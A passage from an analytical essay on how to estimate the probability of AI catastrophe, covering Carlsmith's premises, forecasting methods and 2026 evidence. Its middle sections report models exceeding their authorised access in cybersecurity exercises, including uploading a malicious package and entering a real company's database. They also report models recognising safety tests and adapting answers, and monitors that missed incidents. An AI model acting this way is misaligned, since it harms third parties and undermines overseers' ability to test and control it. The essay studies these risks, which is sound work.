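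| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not revise them in the text.

Carlsmith gives a reason for most of the numbers. The second premise could fail because collections of narrow, specialised programs might do most of the work we want from AI. The fourth could fail because smaller accidents would probably come first and people might learn from them. The fifth gets only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of the end of human control. But Carlsmith bases the number for the first premise on a personal forecast of AI progress, without defending it, and admits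 to not having thought much about the sixth premise.

None of these reasons determines a number. Someone could accept everything Carlsmith writes about smaller accidents and still put the fourth premise at 50% or 80%. Multiplying the six probabilities is valid, but each one is subjective, so the result isn't a deductive estimate of the sort Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

That can still be an improvement. Two people who disagree about the total can find out which premise they disagree about, and researchers can look for evidence on each premise separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) does this with a slightly different list of claims, including whether AI systems will know if they are in training or in use. AI has also advanced quickly since 2021. Someone who now takes the first two premises for granted and keeps Carlsmith's other four numbers gets

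0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%.

So doubts about whether anyone could build such systems and would want to build them only halved the original estimate. The other four premises, which are mostly about how hard the systems are to control and whether people could recover from a failure, cut it about tenfold.

The total is very sensitive to the inputs. Six premises at 30% each give 0.07%, while six at 90% give 53%, so a threefold difference at each step becomes a 729-fold difference at the end. Lowering each of Carlsmith's probabilities by just ten percentage points reduces the total to 1.6%, and raising each by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, increases it to 12.7%. It's hard to imagine what evidence would show that 40% is right for the third premise and 50% is wrong.

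Carlsmith acknowledged that the total ranged from about 1% with low values for the premises to about 40% with high values, and that the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations were most salient that day. Carlsmith also suspected that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and noted that most of the people consulted were friends and colleagues already worried about AI.

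### Too many steps, too few routes

Some critics think this method produces figures that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, calls the mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith discusses several versions of it.

People may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises are true. Suppose that two steps both depend on whether AI companies are careless. If they are, each step has a 90% chance, and if they aren't, each has a 10% chance. Someone who thinks that carelessness is as likely as not will give each step 50% on its own, and may multiply the two to get 25%. The correct answer is

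0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41%.

If the first step has happened, the companies are probably careless, so the second step should be given a probability of 82%. A forecaster estimating Carlsmith's fifth premise should likewise picture a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage that people failed to prevent, but such a world is hard to picture.

People are also reluctant to give any premise a probability near 100%, so a longer list of premises tends to produce a lower final probability. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to about 35%. To test for this, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The test is weak, as Carlsmith acknowledges, because anyone who has already worked through the six-premise version knows roughly what the answer ought to be.

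But using fewer steps can also mislead. Someone asked directly for the chance of an AI takeover may picture one vivid story and forget how many things have to go wrong for it to happen. Carlsmith observes that a flaw in one method doesn't make another better, and that some events really do require many things to happen.

The other objection is that the argument omits some routes to disaster. A company might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore describes the 5% as a lower bound even for this kind of disaster and would add "maybe" a percentage point or two. The argument also leaves out people who use AI to seize power or to kill on a huge scale, AI failures that don't involve power-seeking, and everything after 2070.

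Adding steps to a route to disaster lowers the estimated risk, because the probabilities of the steps multiply, but adding separate routes raises it. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a 9.6% chance of at least one disaster. A sceptic can therefore get a low number by listing every step in one route, and a worried forecaster can get a high number by listing many routes, and both can calculate correctly. A complete analysis would include every step of every route, but nobody knows what a complete list would look like.

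### Averaging over uncertain premises

According to Schukraft, the Open Philanthropy contest also awarded a third prize to *'Dissolving' AI Risk* by Alex Bates, which tries to account for uncertainty about the premises. Statisticians call this parameter uncertainty, meaning that the steps in the calculation are fixed but the numbers that go into them are uncertain.

Bates asked 42 people, mostly readers of online forums where AI risk is a regular topic, for their probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's premises. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each premise separately, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Many of the products were very small, because one low answer makes the whole product low and the other answers, being at most 100%, cannot raise it. Slightly more than half of the products were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or more.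 Bates summarised them with a geometric mean of about 1.6%, well below what most of the respondents would have said.

Critics objected to the choice of average, and I think the arithmetic supports them. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. The probability to bet on is the ordinary average, 15.5%. If half of a thousand planets faced each level of risk, about 155 would be lost. The geometric mean of the odds gives 6.2%, which would predict only 62 losses. For Bates's simulated totals, the ordinary average is just under 10%.

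Because Bates presented the totals as possible worlds we might be living in, the ordinary average is the right one to use. A geometric mean can be sensible for combining several experts' estimates of the same quantity.

Another problem is that mixing different people's answers makes the total too low, as in the example of the careless companies. A person who thinks AI will be hard to control probably also thinks that people will struggle to recover from a failure, and picking each answer from a different person breaks that connection. Bates acknowledged this weakness, and also that the exercise takes Carlsmith's list of premises as given. Resampling cannot account for any important routes that the list omits.

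The spread of the totals still shows how responsive the estimate is to new information. If most plausible sets of premises give a probability near zero and a few give more than half, finding out which premises are true could change the estimate enormously. Bates thought the most useful thing to learn was whether people could contain an AI system that was already trying to take power.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

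All these calculations assume that the argument behind them is sound. Ord and colleagues showed how much that assumption can matter when the estimated risk is very low. Suppose that a scientific report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the chance of the disaster if the report's argument is correct. The overall probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

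In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The second part of the sum is then one in a million, while the first is only about one in a billion. A reader of the report should therefore put the risk at roughly a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

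The chance that the report's argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many errors never lead to a retraction. In hospitals, where staff have strong reasons to be careful, roughly 1–2% of drug doses are wrong.

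A calculation can also be wrong because the model or theory behind it is wrong. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it from within.

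The paper's main case study is particle accelerators. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider might create a hypothetical substance called strange matter, which would convert the planet into more strange matter. An influential safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis reached that figure in about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

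Its reasoning had a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. But people can only observe a universe in which their own planet has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year. The error turned out to be harmless, but nobody could have known that before checking.

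The same reasoning applies to AI, where the arguments are newer and much less rigorous than those in particle physics. Suppose, for illustration, that any argument about AI risk has a 10% chance of being badly flawed, and that the risk is 10% if the argument is flawed.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Risk after allowing for flaws |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.5% |
| 99.9% | 90.9% |

The very low figure rises a thousandfold. The very high one falls by only nine percentage points, but that raises humanity's chance of avoiding disaster from one in a thousand to about one in eleven. Ord and colleagues note the same symmetry, though they focus mainly on low estimates. The middle figure hardly changes, partly because it was already close to the 10% risk we assumed if the argument is flawed, so its stability doesn't make it well founded.

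Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to suspect that forecasters overestimate the risk from AI, but if past cases and theory can't support an estimate of 10%, they also can't support one as low as 0.01%.

A sceptic who gives 0.01% can reasonably reply that the estimate may not rely on any single argument and may already allow for mistakes. The correction also needs a figure for the risk if the argument is flawed, and there is no more evidence for that figure than for the original estimate. As Narayanan and Kapoor put it, no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong. A sceptic who thinks that almost every imagined way for the world to end is extremely unlikely can also give a tiny figure for the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues accept similar reasoning about dropping a pencil, which could destroy the world only if nearly everything we believe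 is mistaken. Whether the same reasoning applies to superintelligence depends on whether it is more like a pencil or a new predator, which is the reference class problem again.

Independent arguments are a better way to support a low figure. Physicists who studied whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole gave three arguments, all of which must fail for the danger to be real. They argued that any such black hole would evaporate, that one which didn't would probably be unable to lose its electric charge, and that a stable, neutral one that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars we can still see.

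A sceptic about AI risk could likewise argue that companies will find ways to make their systems safe, that they will notice dangerous behaviour before releasing a system, and that people could shut down any system that went wrong. If each of these safeguards had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a thousand. But they might well fail together, because a system that can hide its intentions from the people who train it could also pass their tests, and might behave well after release until nobody could switch it off.

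## What tests and incidents with current AI systems add

When Carlsmith set out the six premises in 2021, nobody had an AI system capable enough to test most of them. By late 2026, researchers could study models (trained AI systems, such as the versions of Claude) that could do a day's skilled programming without help. Some of these models had broken into real companies' computers. Forecasters now have far better evidence about how quickly AI is improving and how it misbehaves. They know less about whether safeguards will keep working on more capable systems, and almost nothing about whether people could recover from a disaster.

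### How fast capabilities are growing

METR, a group that tests advanced AI, rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete. A model with a "time horizon" of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a human expert five hours. The record was roughly five hours in January 2026, when the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A new model soon reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra was calling the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

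The 12-hour estimate was uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 5 hours to 66, because METR had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, then one of Anthropic's most advanced models, 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual scores. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

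In November METR reported on whether AI is speeding up AI research, after its staff had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate is that the company's models have improved on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

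Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up in the research work behind it. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, so methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both research work and computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally, the speed-up in methods is only the square root of the speed-up in the work, so the work must be going four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easiest discoveries sooner. If better AI keeps speeding up research, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

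Each stage of this calculation adds an assumption, and the extrapolation adds the biggest. The measurements mostly cover tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well they apply to more complex work. Lorica still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

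Knowing how fast AI will progress would answer only part of the question. A forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow could not go above 10% on evidence about speed alone.

### Whether models pursue unintended goals

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered real systems outside the test during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model had to hack a simulated target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it on. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.

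In July Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and the company accepted this. Its researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention real harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and calls the model's behaviour reckless.

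Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated it as within the exercise's scope, almost without question. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

So a capable model will sometimes do serious damage to finish a job. That is weaker evidence for the unintended power-seeking in Carlsmith's argument, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to conceal what they had done. But the argument also covers a model that has no hidden goals and takes whatever access would help with its task, as Mythos 5 did on a small scale.

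It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, and found seven runs this serious, or about one in 69 million. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a hacking test on Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, so the reference class problem arises again even with plenty of data. Most of Anthropic's transcripts showed no sign of internet access, whereas AISI deliberately switched it on and ran the model without its usual safeguards against hacking.

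Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may be better at noticing tests.

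### Tests that a model can recognise

OpenAI has found that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that detects a test may give the answers its evaluators expect instead of behaving as it would in daily use. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models may detect tests more often than the company believes.

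Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that testers think a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A safe model passes their test 95% of the time. A dangerous one passes 20% of the time if it can't recognise the test, and 90% of the time if it can. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities that the model is dangerous:

| | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
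| A dangerous model can't recognise the test | 2.3% | 64% |
| A dangerous model can recognise the test | 9.5% | 18% |

In the first row, a pass is reassuring and a fail is alarming. In the second, a pass should barely change the testers' estimate of whether the model is dangerous, because dangerous models pass nearly as often as safe ones. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, and a ratio of one would justify no change at all.

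Recognising a test doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since a safe model can recognise one too. Recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour look worse than it would be in real use. In Anthropic's simulated version, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might be more careful with real systems, but Mythos 5 had also written that its surroundings were simulated while it was attacking real systems.

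### Whether safeguards hold

Anthropic also checked whether its current safeguards would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. A second set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The company's tests before release had not revealed such severe misalignment (behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions). It did not discover the earliest incident, which happened in January, until August.

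Anthropic's ratings of the risk from its own models have risen slightly. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings was "low". In that month's risk report, Anthropic claims that severe misalignment running undetected through a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". If such misalignment exists, the company claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

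Anthropic's case also relies on the models' limits. Its first claim is that they are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to act without people noticing. The company acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly as models get larger.

A low risk rating based on what models cannot yet do holds only while those limits last, so the rating for the models of July 2026 is a poor guide to the models of 2027, especially if METR is right that progress has doubled in speed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

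Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI (2026) found signs that oversight is getting worse as models improve. Their paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

### What the companies keep private

Much of the best evidence is not public. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the material could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence.

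METR's access has also varied. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their "relatively lightweight" *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could edit the published summary. The November investigation went much deeper, but Anthropic dropped a planned check partway through, which would have examined how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

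Better access wouldn't solve everything, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify and wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible.

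The secrecy also makes disagreement harder to interpret. If an Anthropic researcher puts the chance of extinction at 30% and an outside economist puts it at 3%, they may simply have seen different evidence, as the American officials and ElBaradei had in the Syrian case.

### Whether society could recover

Tests of AI systems can't show how people would respond to a disaster. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites one study in which models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time and another in which they recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. These figures are precise, but they don't show when a model would start to deceive people, how society would react, or how far leaders would defer to a machine in a real crisis. Lohn concludes that our uncertainty about existential risk from AI still comes mostly from ignorance, which repeating the same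 tests would do little to reduce.

The incidents of 2026 are some evidence that people learn from small accidents, as Carlsmith expected. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident, and by October it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But an organisation could end these accidents by switching off a test, so they reveal little about a system that people can't switch off.

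### How far the findings should move a forecast

The invented finding in the first section had a likelihood ratio of three, which raised one forecast from 5% to 13.6% but another from 0.1% to only 0.3%. The break-ins probably deserve a lower ratio, because companies would be training powerful models to finish difficult tasks and testing them on hacking exercises whether or not disaster is coming, and sooner or later someone would set up an exercise wrongly. Evidence of a model secretly working towards a goal of its own would be stronger, because it would be much less likely to appear in a safe world. The four incidents are also not independent findings, since they all involved one company's models in exercises built by the same outside partner.

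Evidence about one premise can also raise the total probability only so far. Granting Carlsmith's first two premises and keeping his other four probabilities gives a total of 9.9%. Suppose the incidents are three times as likely if safe systems are much harder to build, which is the third premise, than if they are not. The probability of that premise then rises from 40% to 67%, and the total rises to 16.5%. Even certainty about the third premise would raise the total to only 24.7%, because the last three probabilities are unchanged.

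A sceptic might accept all those numbers except one, and give a one-in-a-thousand chance that the damage would grow into permanent disempowerment. Their estimate would start at 0.025%, and certainty about the third premise would raise it to only 0.062%. In practice the incidents should affect the later premises a little too, since a company that misread its own models in July might also misread a much larger accident. But someone who doubts that AI could ever overpower humanity has little reason to change their mind after a model broke into a database.

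A sceptic can fairly describe the incidents as ordinary engineering failures. They happened in hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, the models stuck to their tasks, and the organisations involved fixed the set-ups. More worryingly, Anthropic's tests gave no warning and its first explanation was wrong. The sceptic still has the better case about the models of mid-2026, since METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. But there is good reason not to extend that verdict to later models, because it depends partly on limits to what models can do, and models are becoming more capable. Any probability of extinction drawn from these findings would rely heavily on a prior.

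People already worried about AI risk can also differ over how much to change their views. Cotra called METR's November findings the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found the situation just as grim but changed his views only slightly, because he had already expected roughly this result.

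## Whether forecasters' past accuracy is a reason to trust them

A forecaster who can't show the evidence behind a probability of extinction may ask people to trust their judgement instead. Such trust is often reasonable. A patient can sensibly follow a doctor's advice without understanding the diagnosis if the doctor has usually been right. Superforecasters seem to have the best claim to this trust, but their records come mostly from questions about the near future, which are very unlike questions about human extinction.

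### How to score a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

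The Brier score also reflects how well forecasters tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, shown here without its minus sign. Lower is better for both scores in this table.

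| Forecast | Brier, event doesn't happen | Brier, event happens | Log penalty, event doesn't happen | Log penalty, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

The Brier and log scores are both "proper", which means that forecasters get the best average result by stating what they believe. But forecasts of 1% and one in a million get nearly the same Brier score whatever happens. The log score separates them clearly only if the event happens.

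Forecasts on ordinary questions can be very well calibrated. *The knowability of the future* covers about a million resolved prediction-market contracts, and events generally happened about as often as the prices implied. The study also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). The forecasts were made between a few hours and a few years ahead.

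The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that calibration describes all of a person's forecasts together, and is no evidence of whether a single probability for an unprecedented event is any good. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that nobody should believe an election forecaster who suddenly announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, even if the forecaster has an excellent record. The Institute's claim may be slightly too strong, because a good record could at least show that a person avoids common mistakes such as overconfidence. Whether avoiding those mistakes improves forecasts of extinction is partly an empirical question, which the XPT's organisers wanted to test.

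### The first results from the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The questions about AI included four on how well it would do in tests and competitions. Three of these concerned test scores: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

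| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If each group is treated as a single forecaster and the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But the results all depend on how fast the same kind of AI model improves, so one surprise probably produced most of the others. Treating them as a single test gives a ratio of about 2.5 (24.6 ÷ 9.7), which is some evidence for the experts' view but far from decisive.

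Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. The experts' advantage on the four AI questions did not extend to climate technology, where everyone was too optimistic, especially the experts. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may simply tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

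Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters could not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. These algorithms are no use for forecasting existential risk, because both would predict that humanity never goes extinct, and that prediction could not be proved wrong before an extinction happened.

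Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a reason to prefer a group's median to one famous person's forecast. Even the median did not beat trend extrapolation, however. A median mostly removes errors that differ from person to person. It does little about errors that people share, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, and the forecasters shared their errors about AI progress.

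The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This test is weak because the questions were few and may have revealed little about participants' skill, so it could have missed a modest link. It is not yet known whether more accurate forecasters tend to be more or less worried.

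People worried about AI can fairly point out that superforecasters, who gave lower estimates of extinction, also underestimated AI progress more. But this doesn't justify the experts' figures for extinction, because the olympiad is weak evidence about whether people would lose control of AI. The results are a bigger problem for sceptics who rely on superforecasters. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if either group's estimates deserved any weight, it was the forecasting experts', because past research had found domain experts to be less accurate. In the XPT, however, domain experts were not less accurate. This doesn't affect Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, because they don't think either group's record can justify a numerical estimate.

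### Forecasts of AI progress since then

Forecasters who are very worried about AI have done reasonably well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Their median forecast for the best AI score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and seven points too high on a programming test.

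The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. But they thought public concern about the technology would rise about three times as high as it did. Some also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

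So these forecasters were not exaggerating AI progress, at least over one year. We can't use their record to decide which of them to believe about the longer term, because those who expected AI to surpass humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

LEAP's forecasters also seem to have been too cautious. In April and May 2026 they predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

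In the same survey, superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had since the previous summer. They also now expected AI to match top professionals at most desk work slightly earlier than experts did, with a median of 2047 compared with the experts' 2050. Good forecasters ought to revise their estimates like this after a mistake, but the revisions also make superforecasters' low estimates from 2022 a poor guide to what the same people would say today.

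But the mistakes have continued. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI had solved one by November. One such miss proves little, since things with a 5% chance do happen, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a bias. Alexander notes that some experts think there is nothing unusual to explain.

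Anyone who believes there is a bias should expect AI to arrive sooner, but the speed of progress is only one part of an estimate of existential risk.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor also use a thought experiment to argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster overestimates the probability of very unlikely events.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that some overestimation of very small probabilities is "simply empirically undetectable". Suppose two forecasters, F and G, forecast events whose true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, and both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need to make around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance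 of getting the better log score, and a trillion to have the same chance with the Brier score.

Their calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events. The number of forecasts that each of them needs is roughly

N = 2.7 × V ÷ d²,

where d is F's average advantage per question, V is the variance of the difference between their scores on a question, and 2.7 comes from the 95% requirement. With the log score, d is only 0.000025, because F and G differ on just one question in a hundred and usually not by much.

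When they forecast different events, luck affects every question. F might be unlucky with a string of coin tosses that G never had to forecast. V is then about 0.5, and N is about 2.2 billion. When they forecast the same events, they share that luck. On 99% of questions they give the same answer and get the same score, so V falls to about 0.000025 and

N = 2.7 × 0.000025 ÷ 0.000025² ≈ 108,000.

| | Log score | Brier score |
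|---|---|---|
| F and G forecast different events | 2.2 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| F and G forecast the same events | 108,000 | 81,000 |

(Narayanan and Kapoor were giving orders of magnitude, which is why their figure for the log score is lower.)

Forecasting tournaments usually give everyone the same questions, so the smaller numbers are more relevant. Almost all the useful information comes from the roughly 1,080 questions, out of 108,000, where the true probability is below 1%. About five of those events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply about eleven. An evaluator who could pick out the rare events in advance would therefore need only about a thousand questions. Even fewer would be needed if the events were extremely rare. If G were right to give each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened.

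A floor of 1% is therefore detectable, but much lower ones are harder to detect. Showing that one in 10,000 is too high takes about 30,000 independent questions in which the event never happens, and showing the same for one in a million takes about three million. A person couldn't answer that many, though an AI system perhaps could. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. Even with an AI system, someone would still have to find thousands of suitable questions and wait for the answers.

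Differences between forecasters on ordinary events can easily hide a fault in their forecasts of rare ones when a single score covers both. Scoring forecasts of rare events separately avoids this, provided the evaluator chooses the questions before knowing the answers. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that if people judge forecasts only in cases where a disaster occurred, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time. The press does something like this when it celebrates the one economist who foresaw a crash.

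*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) proves that two forecasts of a quantity, such as the height of next year's worst flood, can disagree greatly about extremes and still have almost the same expected score under any proper scoring rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds, mainly because of the reference class problem. If an evaluator showed that a forecaster exaggerates the chances of coups, earthquakes and stock market crashes, that would be some reason to lower the same person's estimate for AI. But it wouldn't show that the estimate was too high, because nobody knows whether the chance of extinction from AI is one in a million or one in ten.

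### Whether scoring rules encourage high estimates

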